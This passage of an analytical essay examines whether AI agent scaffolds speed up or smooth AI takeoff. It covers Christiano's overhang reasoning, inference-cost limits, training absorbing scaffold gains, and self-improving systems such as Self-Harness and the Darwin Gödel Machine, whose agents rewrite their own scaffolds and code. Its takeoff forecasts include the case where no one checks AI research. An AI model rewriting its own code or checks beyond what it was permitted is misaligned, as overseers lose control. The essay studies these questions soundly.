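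Let $r$ be the share of a day that comes back and $v$ the value of a later day relative to a day now. Speeding up by one day costs one day now and returns $r$ days worth $v$ each, so the net benefit, in present days, is

$$rv - 1.$$

The trade is worthwhile only if $rv > 1$. With $v = 2$, Christiano's range gives these results:

| Share returned ($r$) | $r \times v$ | Net benefit, in present days | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
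|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 day |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | half a day |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.8 | a tenth of a day |

His central guess therefore breaks even exactly, and powerful AI still arrives half a day sooner. The total time before it arrives shrinks in every row, so any benefit must come from moving time from a period when people can do little with it to one when they can do more.

The result is sensitive to $v$. If a later day is worth four present days, the central guess gives a net benefit of one day, and the trade is worthwhile whenever more than a quarter of the time comes back. Christiano thought later time might be worth much more than double. But if every value of $r$ from 0 to 0.9 is equally likely, the average is 0.45, and with $v = 2$ the trade loses a tenth of a day.

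Nobody has measured $v$, and there are reasons to doubt that it is high. Perhaps most of the useful policy research comes from a small group of altruists who would work equally hard whether or not the danger was visible. Christiano found this implausible, because both the amount and the quality of the research had grown as AI improved. He did not count the help of AI systems, which will do much of the thinking later on, because he thought its two effects cancelled out. It makes a later day more productive, but it also makes progress faster and a day harder to win back.

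### Why Christiano advised against doing it on purpose

Christiano tentatively guessed that better scaffolds were good on balance, but he was ambivalent because he thought successful agents would attract money to AI in general and leave less time to react to the risks. He also strongly discouraged working on scaffolds to improve safety. He thought this would be inefficient because researchers with commercial motives were already looking for the same improvements.

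Christiano's guess also rested on a separate claim, that agents built from steps people can read are safer than larger models that do the same work internally. Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong disputed this because he expected developers to train agents end to end. Christiano said that without the safety advantage, he would be ambivalent about whether to speed up or slow down work on scaffolds.

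The argument gets stronger as the overhang gets larger. Christiano wrote that if GPT-4 could already transform the world with the right scaffold, by far the most important thing would be to notice this, slow the training of stronger models, and get the useful work out of the relatively safe ones.

This argument gets weaker as scaffolds attract more investment. Speeding up every part of AI progress by one day would bring powerful AI one day closer, so the average of $r$ across all kinds of progress must be zero. Neglected areas have an above-average $r$ because they can expand easily later, while areas that already receive heavy investment have a below-average $r$. Christiano thought $r$ was probably positive for software and well below zero for the quantity and quality of chips. A negative value means a day of acceleration now causes further acceleration later.

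The guess of half a day therefore applies to 2023, when scaffolds were still mostly hobbyist projects. By 2026, some major coding scaffolds had several releases a week. By Christiano's reasoning, extra work on scaffolds should now return less than it did then, and possibly nothing. Some of the available gains have presumably been made already, which would be good news if his argument is right.

He reasoned about AI as a whole in a similar way. He thought the risk would have been lower if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on many more, much worse computers. Further increases in spending would have been prohibitively difficult, and AI would already have used a much larger share of the world's computers, so a later runaway speed-up might have been several times slower. But by 2023 he thought accelerating AI in general did more harm than good in expectation, because society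 was putting much more effort into adapting to AI and the industry was already on course to scale up by another five orders of magnitude.

### Whether early gains really slow anything down

An obvious reply is that early progress speeds up later progress. A scaffold that makes an agent useful brings in customers, their payments finance larger training runs, and the success attracts researchers to the field. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists such feedback loops, along with data from users and AI tools that speed up research. It also mentions that frightening capabilities can lead to restrictions, which slow progress, but judges that the loops together speed it up.

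Even modest momentum changes the result. Suppose half a day is regained later because the easy gains are gone, but a fifth of a day is lost to the extra investment. Then $r$ is 0.3, and with $v = 2$ the trade loses 0.4 of a day. It is unclear how much of this effect Christiano's estimate of $r$ already includes, because he discusses the growth in investment separately. He knew of the momentum objection and thought theory and the previous ten years of AI counted against it, but he did not give that evidence.

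Later events give the objection more support. In *yams's shortform* on LessWrong, yams argues that AI progress has wildly accelerated chip manufacturing, so people should stop appealing to an overhang of computing power. A reply cites attempts to build and restart nuclear power plants for data centres. Christiano had expected early purchases of chips to cause a slowdown, because the next increase would require the chipmaker TSMC to expand production and the one after that would require new factories. Those steps still take time, but demand from AI seems to have brought the factories sooner. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of that demand scaffolds caused.

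The argument also assumes that later money can make up for earlier neglect. AI Impacts contrasts two simple models of what happens after a pause in AI training. In one, progress catches up with the level it would have reached without the pause, and in the other it only resumes at its old speed. The truth is probably in between, because developers learn from each project and cannot buy that experience all at once. The same should hold for scaffolds. If good ones require years of trial and error, late money cannot produce the gains quickly, so there was never much potential for a sudden rise. Early work then brings powerful AI closer but adds little time to the later rise.

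This view also has a problem if scaffolds help only once models are good enough to use them, because engineers then cannot get the gains years in advance. Christiano himself thought that technical factors would largely determine whether agents succeeded, and that people had built tools such as AutoGPT several times before they worked in practice.

There is little historical evidence for sudden catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while aircraft engines kept improving. In 1963 a car with a jet engine broke the record, and speeds rose very rapidly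 for two years, but they stalled again before quite reaching the old trend. Comments on the LessWrong version discuss the US navy between the world wars as another partial case, but the navies of other great powers show nothing similar.

Most of the explanations in the AI Impacts post concern bans. Temporary bans tend to last, for example, and investors and skilled workers leave a field the government has shut down. These explanations do not apply to scaffolds, which companies neglected without any ban. The land speed record may be more relevant, because a jet-powered car was possible years before anyone broke the record with one. The post suggests that someone might have built one earlier if the record had mattered more. Gains worth a lot of money rarely go unclaimed for decades, and a better coding agent is worth a lot. This suggests that companies will collect most gains from scaffolds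 as they become available, whether or not people concerned about safety encourage them.

The lost day is close to certain, since a better scaffold makes AI more capable now. The returned time is less certain, because it depends on what investors would otherwise have done and on whether people use the later period well. The returned time could still outweigh the lost day, but even if later time is worth double, it has to be at least half a day.

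### Expensive capability and the number of copies

Another argument for a slower rise does not depend on using up easy gains. Some scaffolds produce a more capable system by calling a model many times. Such a system is expensive to run, so at first there can be only a few copies of it.

Until 2024, many forecasts assumed that AI would advance quickly after reaching human level. Training a leading model took far more chips than running it, so the company that trained the first human-level AI could immediately use the same chips to run a vast number of copies. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) quotes one such forecast, of several hundred million copies running for a year. Then OpenAI released o1, a model whose scores rose steadily as it spent more computation on each answer. *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a post from that time, concluded that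 the first human-level AI would cost billions of dollars to train and millions to run. People would then have more time to test it before everyone had it on their phones.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out the consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). With a fixed stock of chips,

$$\text{number of copies} = \frac{\text{total inference compute}}{\text{inference compute per copy}}.$$

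Suppose a company can run a million copies of a plain model. A scaffold that uses 100 times the inference compute leaves it with

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{100} = 10{,}000$$

copies of the more capable system. The price per copy rises by the same factor. If a plain copy costs $1 for work that takes a person an hour, the scaffolded one costs $100, which is more than most employees earn. Ord thinks the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers for a while. Researchers could then study them, and show them to political leaders, before they changed the economy. It would also slow a feedback loop in which cheap AI workers earn profits that pay for more chips and more AI workers. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also expects fewer copies and more expensive first systems if companies put more of their resources into inference for users.

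As in Christiano's argument, the rise would start earlier and be more gradual. With the scaffold, the company would have 10,000 copies sooner and run more as costs fall, instead of waiting for a stronger plain model and then running a million copies at once. A commenter on *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* suggested that "smoother" is a better word than "slower", because additional inference brings human-level AI closer.

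The limit may matter less for AI research than for the wider economy. Ten thousand copies that each do a researcher's work around the clock would still outnumber the researchers at most AI companies. The company also does not have to use the expensive scaffold for everything. Ord points out that users can spend 1,000 times the normal amount of inference on a hard mathematics problem and the normal amount on an easy one. If only 5% of the work needs the hundredfold scaffold, the average cost per copy is

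$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 1 = 5.95$$

times that of the plain model, and the company can run about 168,000 copies.

Many scaffolds raise costs by far less than a factor of 100. SWE-agent raised the cost of each solved bug by about 14% over a bare command line. The argument from cost applies to scaffolds that search through many candidate answers or run large teams of agents, and much less to those that give a model better tools.

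So far, expensive inference also does not seem to explain the progress of AI agents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined METR's data on agents' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Redwood compared the cost of AI and human labour for tasks at each leading model's 50% time horizon, and found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen from one leading model to the next. Even with AI spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. Ord had found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which Redwood disputes. If Redwood is right, a company could pay for far heavier scaffolds than those in the data before its agents cost as much as people, and any gains would add to the existing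 trend.

### How long the cost limit could last

The price of a given level of performance falls quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the price of reaching a fixed score on six benchmarks over three years fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the factor was 40. The formula that converts a compute-equivalent gain into months also works here if the yearly fall in price replaces the growth in compute. Falling prices offset a hundredfold increase in cost after about 25 months if the price falls by a factor of 9 a year, 15 months if the factor is 40, and 8 months if it is 900.

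The shorter times are less certain. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue. Epoch AI also measured prices per million tokens, which may understate the cost of newer models that write more tokens to reach the same score. But *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used the prices of running whole benchmarks and also found that a given score quickly became much cheaper. It also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. A new capability can therefore be expensive when it first appears, even while older ones are becoming cheap.

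Ord later argued that the burden of inference costs would last, because reinforcement learning mainly helps models use longer outputs productively, and companies have to pay for those outputs every time they run the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls fast and that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. For takeoff, the cost of the ability to do AI research matters most. Once even an expensive system has that ability, a delay of 8 to 25 months before it becomes cheap is useful but short.

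A company might shorten the delay by using the expensive systems to find a much more efficient design, a possibility that several commenters on *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* raised. One expected the resulting period of self-improvement to take months, not years, which he still considered a sharp takeoff.

Developers can also train a new model on the results of the expensive one. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, made this point in a reply to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. When a model finds a correct answer after a long search, its developer can remove the dead ends and use the clean solution as training data. The next model then needs less search to find the answer. If a system costs 1,000 times too much to offer to customers, Branwen argued, the company can keep it private and repeat the process, reducing the cost to 100 times the normal level,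 then 10 times, then the normal level itself. The public would then see none of the expensive early versions, and the period of study and preparation that Ord hoped for would happen inside the company, if at all.

Ord describes the same possibility, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its network suggested moves, a search program examined thousands of continuations, and the developers trained the network to predict the result of the search. They repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 40 days, the network with search had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had reduced the computation needed for professional-level play, but the program still needed search to play its best.

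Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the search results are reliable training data. Ord warns that with language models the process might stop improving early, take too long per cycle or need ever larger models. If it works for AI research, the limit on copies would last only as long as it takes to train the next model.

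## The view that training takes over what scaffolds add

If developers can train models to need scaffolds less, as AlphaGo Zero's network came to need search less, each useful scaffold is useful only briefly, because the next model will already have the ability that the scaffold gives today's model. On this view, scaffolds have a small, temporary effect, and the date of takeoff depends mostly on training.

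Scaffolds could still bring takeoff forward a little. A scaffold's lead time is the number of months between a scaffolded system reaching a score and a later model reaching it without that scaffold. If engineers always find a new scaffold when training takes over what the old one added, and each has a lead time of six months, takeoff starts six months earlier than it would without scaffolds. Progress towards takeoff is no faster, because the lead stays constant.

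### How training absorbs a trick

Suppose a scaffold's prompt tells a model to test its code before submitting it. A developer can train the model by reinforcement learning, which means having it attempt thousands of programming tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Attempts that include testing succeed more often, so training strengthens the habit, and the next model tests its code without the instruction.

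A simplified version shows how fast this can happen. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which the model tests its code, $a$ its success rate when it does, and $b$ its success rate when it doesn't. If the developer keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce them, the new share $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

If a model tests its code 5% of the time, and testing raises its success rate from 0.3 to 0.6, the odds that it tests double with each round of training. It then tests its code about 63% of the time after five rounds and 98% after ten. Real training is messier, but it also makes testing more common.

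If the model never tests its code, $p$ is zero and stays at zero. A scaffold can fix this by prompting the model to test. The developer then removes the prompt from the successful runs and trains the model on them. This requires a verifier to identify which runs to keep. Good scaffolds may therefore speed up the training that replaces them.

Training can't take over everything that scaffolds add. A model can learn when to run a test, but some program still has to run it, and training can't give a model access to a customer's files. If training takes over the rest, the remaining scaffolds will be thin, supplying a loop, tools and limits on what the agent may do.

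### From chain of thought to reasoning models

Chain of thought is the clearest case. It began as a prompting trick, and reasoning models such as o1 now write out long reasoning without being asked. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes how a model can be trained to do this. Developers take a model with no post-training and use reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model learns to write a full chain of thought, and its scores also rise on a range of other reasoning tests. This training can achieve more with a few thousand problems than fine-tuning does with millions of worked solutions.

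Interconnects explains this efficiency by arguing that post-training mostly strengthens behaviour the model learned in its first large training run. The essay compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine and then gain a lot of speed by improving everything around them. In one example, better post-training raised a small open model's average score from 35 to 48, with few changes to the original training. The main counterargument is that post-training teaches new skills. One project kept improving a model's mathematics with up to 14.3 million training examples, although most of the gain came early. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can easily check whether a skill was entirely absent from the original training data.

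If the essay is right, older models had an overhang, but scaffolds were a poor way to use it. Prompts produced short chains of thought, and it took reinforcement learning to produce long ones in which the model tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. Testing GPT-4 with an excellent scaffold would probably have missed much of what the model could do with further training. This kind of overhang is also harder for outsiders to use, because they need access to the weights.

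### Training models inside scaffolds

Developers can also train a model in the same scaffold that customers will use. This used to take a lot of engineering because training software was designed to control the agent's loop itself, so engineers had to rewrite each scaffold to fit. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA that leaves the scaffold unchanged and places a relay between it and the model.

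The scaffold sends its requests as if to its usual provider. The relay translates them, passes them to the model in training, and records the exact tokens the model produces and their probabilities. It returns the answer in the format the scaffold expects. After the run, a test suite scores the repair, and training changes how likely the model is to produce those tokens again. Text written by the scaffold serves only as context. *LEGO-RL* (2026) uses a similar relay and keeps sub-agents' calls out of the main agent's training record. With such systems, a company can start training on a new scaffold soon after building it, which should shorten lead times.

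Xu and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, each in a different coding scaffold. Each version was trained on 293 software tasks, with 16 attempts at each task. They measured the share of bugs each version fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, using the same scaffold as in training.

| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
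|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

Training cut the largest difference between scaffolds from 30.8 points to 14. The model's large gain in Codex is weaker evidence for absorption than it looks, because the model mostly seems to have learned to use Codex, whose tools and way of submitting work were unfamiliar to it. Even after training, it fixed fewer bugs in Codex than it had fixed in any of the other scaffolds before training. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model trained in one scaffold does better in another, or with almost no scaffold, as absorption would predict.

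Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, came closer to testing this. They used AlfWorld, the text game about household chores, and gave small Qwen models scaffolds with different amounts of help. The plainest had a one-line description of each tool. The richest had detailed descriptions of the tools, a list of the ones that would work at each moment, and a reminder of what the model was carrying.

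Adding a scaffold's help only after training recovered little of the benefit of training with it. With one training method, a 7-billion-parameter model trained in the plainest scaffold and then tested in the richest scored 22.5 points lower than a model trained in the richest from the start. Results from a second method, which gives credit to individual steps instead of whole runs, better support the view that training takes over what scaffolds add. Models trained this way in the plainest scaffold did about as well as those trained with more help, as long as the tools stayed the same.

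But this skill was fragile. When Kim and colleagues renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into 5, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the second method in the plainest scaffold lost 47.8 points, and 81% of its tool calls were invalid. The one trained in the richest scaffold lost only 17.3 points. With the first method, the model trained in the plainest scaffold fell to 2.7%, below the 13.5% it had scored before training. These models are small and the game is simple, so large models that practise on many kinds of tools may adapt better. Still, a model can learn habits that suit one scaffold without becoming more capable in general.

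If companies trained their models mainly to fit their own scaffolds, each model should do best in its maker's scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 combinations of models, scaffolds and benchmarks and found that this was only partly true. GPT-6 Astra never did best in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 5 did best in Anthropic's Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but on the third, a set of 63 difficult command-line tasks, it solved 36 in the open-source scaffold OpenHands and 31 in Claude Code. The researchers ran each task once, so a gap of five tasks could partly be luck.

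The same comparison includes an example of what absorption might look like. Pi has only four tools and sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can use up the whole run. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi, and on two of the benchmarks it got its best results there. Kimi K3, an open model, lost a run in Pi when an image-editing command hung until the 40-minute deadline. In another scaffold, which stopped the command after five minutes and reported the timeout, Kimi found the cause and finished the task. Astra often set the kind of time limit that Kimi needed the scaffold to set, although the comparison doesn't show how Astra acquired this habit. Strong models can still depend on a scaffold. Claude Opus 5, for example, solved only 19 of the command-line tasks in Pi.

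### The disagreement between Habryka and Christiano

In the 2023 discussion of Christiano's post on sharing information about language model capabilities, Oliver Habryka expected developers to build agents mainly by training them end to end, rewarding the final result of a long task in a complicated environment and letting the model work out the steps. He thought scaffolds that divide a task into subtasks and hand each one to a separate process had achieved almost nothing, and he gave AutoGPT as an example that did not work. Apart from artificial cases, he knew of no task on which this kind of division beat a good prompt.

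Christiano thought chain of thought, simple ways of dividing tasks, and human-like tool use already mattered a lot. He agreed that more complex agents added little so far, but thought they would become important if existing trends continued. He guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences", probably smaller than those from training on human ratings. He was willing to bet that the gaps between a model's answers given instantly, with chain of thought, and with tools would keep widening.

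Another commenter offered Voyager as a counterexample to Habryka. Voyager was an agent that played Minecraft by reading a text description of the game and writing code to act in it. Its developers had removed parts of the scaffold one at a time and found that those parts mattered. The commenter agreed that end-to-end training could produce a better agent, but argued that training is expensive, so for many tasks someone will build a clumsy scaffold that works passably before anyone trains a model to do them well. Habryka accepted Voyager as a good example, but suspected that people built such scaffolds because they lacked access to the models. He thought that if OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, it would use a lot of reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold.

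Habryka was right about the importance of training. Reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models, and systems such as Polar now train agents on the results of whole tasks. Christiano's guess that this would make only a marginal difference looks badly wrong. His bet on widening gaps, which Habryka had doubted, did better, since long reasoning and tools now add far more than short chains of thought did in 2023. But the gaps widened largely because end-to-end training made the written steps longer and more useful.

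They also disagreed about whether people would still be able to follow the steps. Habryka expected chains of thought to become less faithful to the model's real reasoning, and other methods inside the model to replace them. Models still do much of their hardest reasoning in text, which fits Christiano's view. But OpenAI's o3 used some words strangely in its reasoning, such as "disclaim" and "marinade". *faul_sname's Shortform* reports that o3 ignored these words when they appeared in a prompt for no reason, but commented on other random words, which also affected its output. This was an informal test by one user, but it suggests that the model treats some words differently from their ordinary meaning.

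Habryka's scepticism about dividing tasks fits 2023 better than 2026. Current coding agents hand subtasks to other agents, and Anthropic's game maker worked with a separate planner and evaluator. Training may partly explain why these designs work where AutoGPT failed, so their success doesn't clearly favour either side.

### How much is left to draw out

Two years later, commenters on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* had a similar argument. One guessed that the overhang had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had drawn out much of the capability that was easy to reach. The commenter proposed estimating the remaining overhang by looking at how well models do on the kinds of tasks they practise in training, and assuming that better elicitation could make them equally good at messier work. This should usually give an overestimate, although it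 isn't obvious how to compare the two kinds of task.

The same commenter thought that spending vast amounts on inference, perhaps as much as human wages or far more, could give access to capabilities 6 to 12 months early. If plain models improve as if their compute grew 16-fold a year, that lead equals a compute-equivalent gain of 4 to 16, which overlaps with the range of 5 to 30 that Aschenbrenner took from Davidson and colleagues. The two sides may disagree less about the size of the gain than about whether it matters. The commenter thought the cost made this approach somewhat impractical, but a laboratory trying to automate its own research might pay it. Another reply objected that even if inference is used sensibly today, that doesn't show there is little room to use it better.

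A different commenter compared using better scaffolds with waiting for a better model, and noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with little more than a command line, against 74% with a better set-up. The commenter also thought OpenAI's post-training had achieved far more than METR's work on improving its own agents, in which METR (2024) tested several versions of GPT-4. For agents doing open-ended work, the commenter doubted that the best scaffold available in three years would clearly help more than waiting six months for a better model. This was a guess about scaffolds only. The commenter was more worried about gains from post-training, because reasoning models had shown that such gains could go unnoticed.

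One reply pointed out that companies build products such as Cursor and Claude Code for a reason. But a product can be worth building for its convenience even if it adds little to what the model can do. The commenter who favoured waiting noted that the makers of these products don't usually advertise SWE-bench scores, while companies releasing new models do.

The case for a remaining overhang is stronger for messy tasks whose goals are hard to check. Several commenters discussed Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business, and AI Village, in which agents use computers to pursue open-ended projects. One thought many of the agents' mistakes came from poor elicitation, because such mistakes were much rarer in Claude Code. This commenter guessed that developers had spent at least ten times as many hours on Claude Code's scaffold as on the agents' scaffolds. Anthropic also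 blamed a lack of scaffolding for many of the mistakes Claude made when running a small shop. Another commenter replied that models are better at coding than at using a screen, so the comparison with Claude Code shows little.

Models learn a scaffold's tricks most easily in training when a verifier can score the results, so scaffolds may keep their advantage longest on tasks without a verifier. But many scaffolds also need a verifier to choose between answers, and these scaffolds will have trouble on the same tasks. On such tasks, the advantage is more likely to come from better tools and memory, which can help even when nobody can score the final result. AI research includes tasks with and without a verifier. A laboratory can measure whether a change makes training faster, and train models to find such changes, but it can't easily score a decision about what to study next.

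## The view that scaffolds can drive their own improvement

A scaffold is an ordinary program, so a model that writes code can rewrite one in minutes and run the new version immediately. If a better scaffold also makes the model better at writing scaffolds, each version could help produce the next, with no training run in between. This loop could make takeoff fast as well as early.

Models could already do a little of this work in 2024. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) cite METR's tests of OpenAI's o1-preview on seven AI research tasks. The model made headway on two of them, building a scaffold for another model and fine-tuning one. Eth and Davidson also examine whether better software alone could lead to runaway progress once AI does the research. Davidson was the first author of the 2023 survey of post-training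 enhancements.

### A feedback loop with the chips held constant

Eth and Davidson use "software" to mean nearly everything except the hardware: the network's design, the training method, the data, fine-tuning, prompts and the scaffold. Their scenario starts when AI systems can do all the work of AI research, from choosing questions to running experiments. The number of chips stays fixed from then on. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and these researchers find further improvements. If the cycle keeps getting faster, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

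Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson give the example of a company with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers, and each later doubling doubles that number again. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and just over one month, and progress accelerates.

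The general condition uses a quantity $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. To double software once, total effort must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. But each doubling of software also doubles the research capacity, so the time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

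Doublings get shorter only if $r$ is above 1. If the first takes a month, the next four go like this:

| | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 8 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 5 days |
| Time to improve 32-fold | 300 days | 152 days | 74 days |

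With $r = 3$, the formula predicts infinitely many further doublings in the following eight days. That can't happen, so $r$ must fall as software approaches the limits of the hardware. The "fizzle" in the first column is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it still includes a roughly 30-fold gain in a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be comparable to recent progress from software and hardware combined, and it would come when AI could already do all AI research.

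The table is based on the assumption that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025) drop this assumption in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, where the ratio between successive doubling times is $2^{p(1/r-1)}$ and $p$ is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. They put $p$ at about 0.3. With $r = 3$, each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, instead of 63%. With their median $r$ of 1.2, it takes 97% as long, so progress barely accelerates.

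Most of the speed in their median case therefore comes from the initial speedup at full automation. They assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, and that this immediately makes software progress about 8 times faster, with a range of 2 to 32 times.

Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion between 30% and 60% if hardware stays constant and people don't prevent it. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into less than a year, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years of progress. For four months instead of a year, the figures are about 40% and 10%. All of these estimates assume that AI has already automated AI research and that nobody pauses to check its work. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation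 and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. They cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

### How much of the estimate depends on scaffolds

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate that $r$ was about 1.4 for image recognition between 2012 and 2022. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows more capable models, then multiply by 1.45 for post-training enhancements, which include scaffolds, and get about 4. They then lower $r$ to 3 because the computing power for experiments no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can't make the easy gains available at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns get worse as software improves.

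Without the factor of 1.45, and with every other step the same, the estimate of $r$ would be about 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Davidson and Houlden's median case for acceleration therefore depends on gains from scaffolds, fine-tuning and prompting, which they don't separate. They warn that returns to all three may diminish steeply while the underlying model stays fixed. Their range for $r$ runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the true value could be on either side of 1.

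Scaffolds might also help AI researchers get around two obstacles, the fixed number of chips available for experiments and the time it takes to train new models. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, even an unlimited series of runs takes 20 months in total, or eight months if each takes 75% as long. A new scaffold needs no training run, and experiments on scaffolds usually need much less computing power than experiments on training. Eth and Davidson therefore expect a higher $r$ if better prompts and scaffolds can produce large gains.

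### From proofs to test scores

The idea of a program that improves itself is much older than language models. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces it to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. This theoretical program rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. In practice, nobody can prove this for an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on the model's training and the task.

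Newer systems test a change by trying it and checking the score. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, an agent programmed new agents, tested them and used the results to design the next ones, but its own design stayed the same. In Gödel Agent, one system both solved the tasks and rewrote itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

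### Self-Harness, step by step

The loop is easiest to follow in a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had a model revise the scaffold it was running in, without help from engineers or a stronger model. The starting scaffold was deliberately minimal, with a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. Each round has four steps:

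1. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the system records its messages, its tool calls and the verifier's results.
2. The system groups the failed runs by what the verifier rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general habit lay behind it. Two runs that both hit a time limit can end up in different groups if they got stuck for different reasons.
3. The same model, in the current scaffold, receives these groups along with a record of what already works. It proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure.
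4. The system tests each edit on the original tasks and on a second set whose runs the model never sees. It keeps an edit if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither, then merges the compatible edits it has kept into the next scaffold.

In one task, the model MiniMax M2.5 had to count the tokens in part of a dataset. It explored the data for a long time and stopped without writing the answer file. The edits that survived testing added instructions to create the required file early and, after 50 tool messages, to stop repeating itself and take the smallest remaining step. With the new scaffold, it wrote the file and read it back before finishing. Another model, Qwen3.5, tended to repeat failed commands, and one of its edits added an instruction not to retry the same command with the same parameters.

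Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and AppWorld consists of tasks that involve several simulated apps.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

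The smaller gains may be partly due to chance. The model couldn't see its runs on the second set of tasks, but their scores helped determine which edits were kept, so that set wasn't an independent test. If scores vary by chance and ties are rare, an edit with no effect will pass on both sets about one time in four, so a system that tries many edits will keep some that passed by luck. GLM-5's gain on the second set of SWE-bench tasks, from 48.5% to 50.0%, is one more success in 66 attempts. Chance can't plausibly explain gains of 20 to 40 points.

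However, the large gains are over a very plain scaffold. Telling an agent to write the answer file early and to stop repeating failed commands is useful, but a competent engineer would probably have done it too. The experiment shows that models can do this engineering themselves, which matters if every new model needs a slightly different scaffold. It is weaker evidence that they can go beyond what engineers already know how to do.

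### The Darwin Gödel Machine and Meta-Harness

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests more directly whether agents that improve themselves also get better at making further improvements. It began with one coding agent that had tools for running commands and editing files. To make a new agent, the system picks an existing one, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent analyses its own test records, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The system keeps every new agent that can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents, because a later improvement may build on them.

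After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, a separate run used o3-mini to solve the tasks and raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Jenny Zhang and colleagues report significant costs for its model calls.

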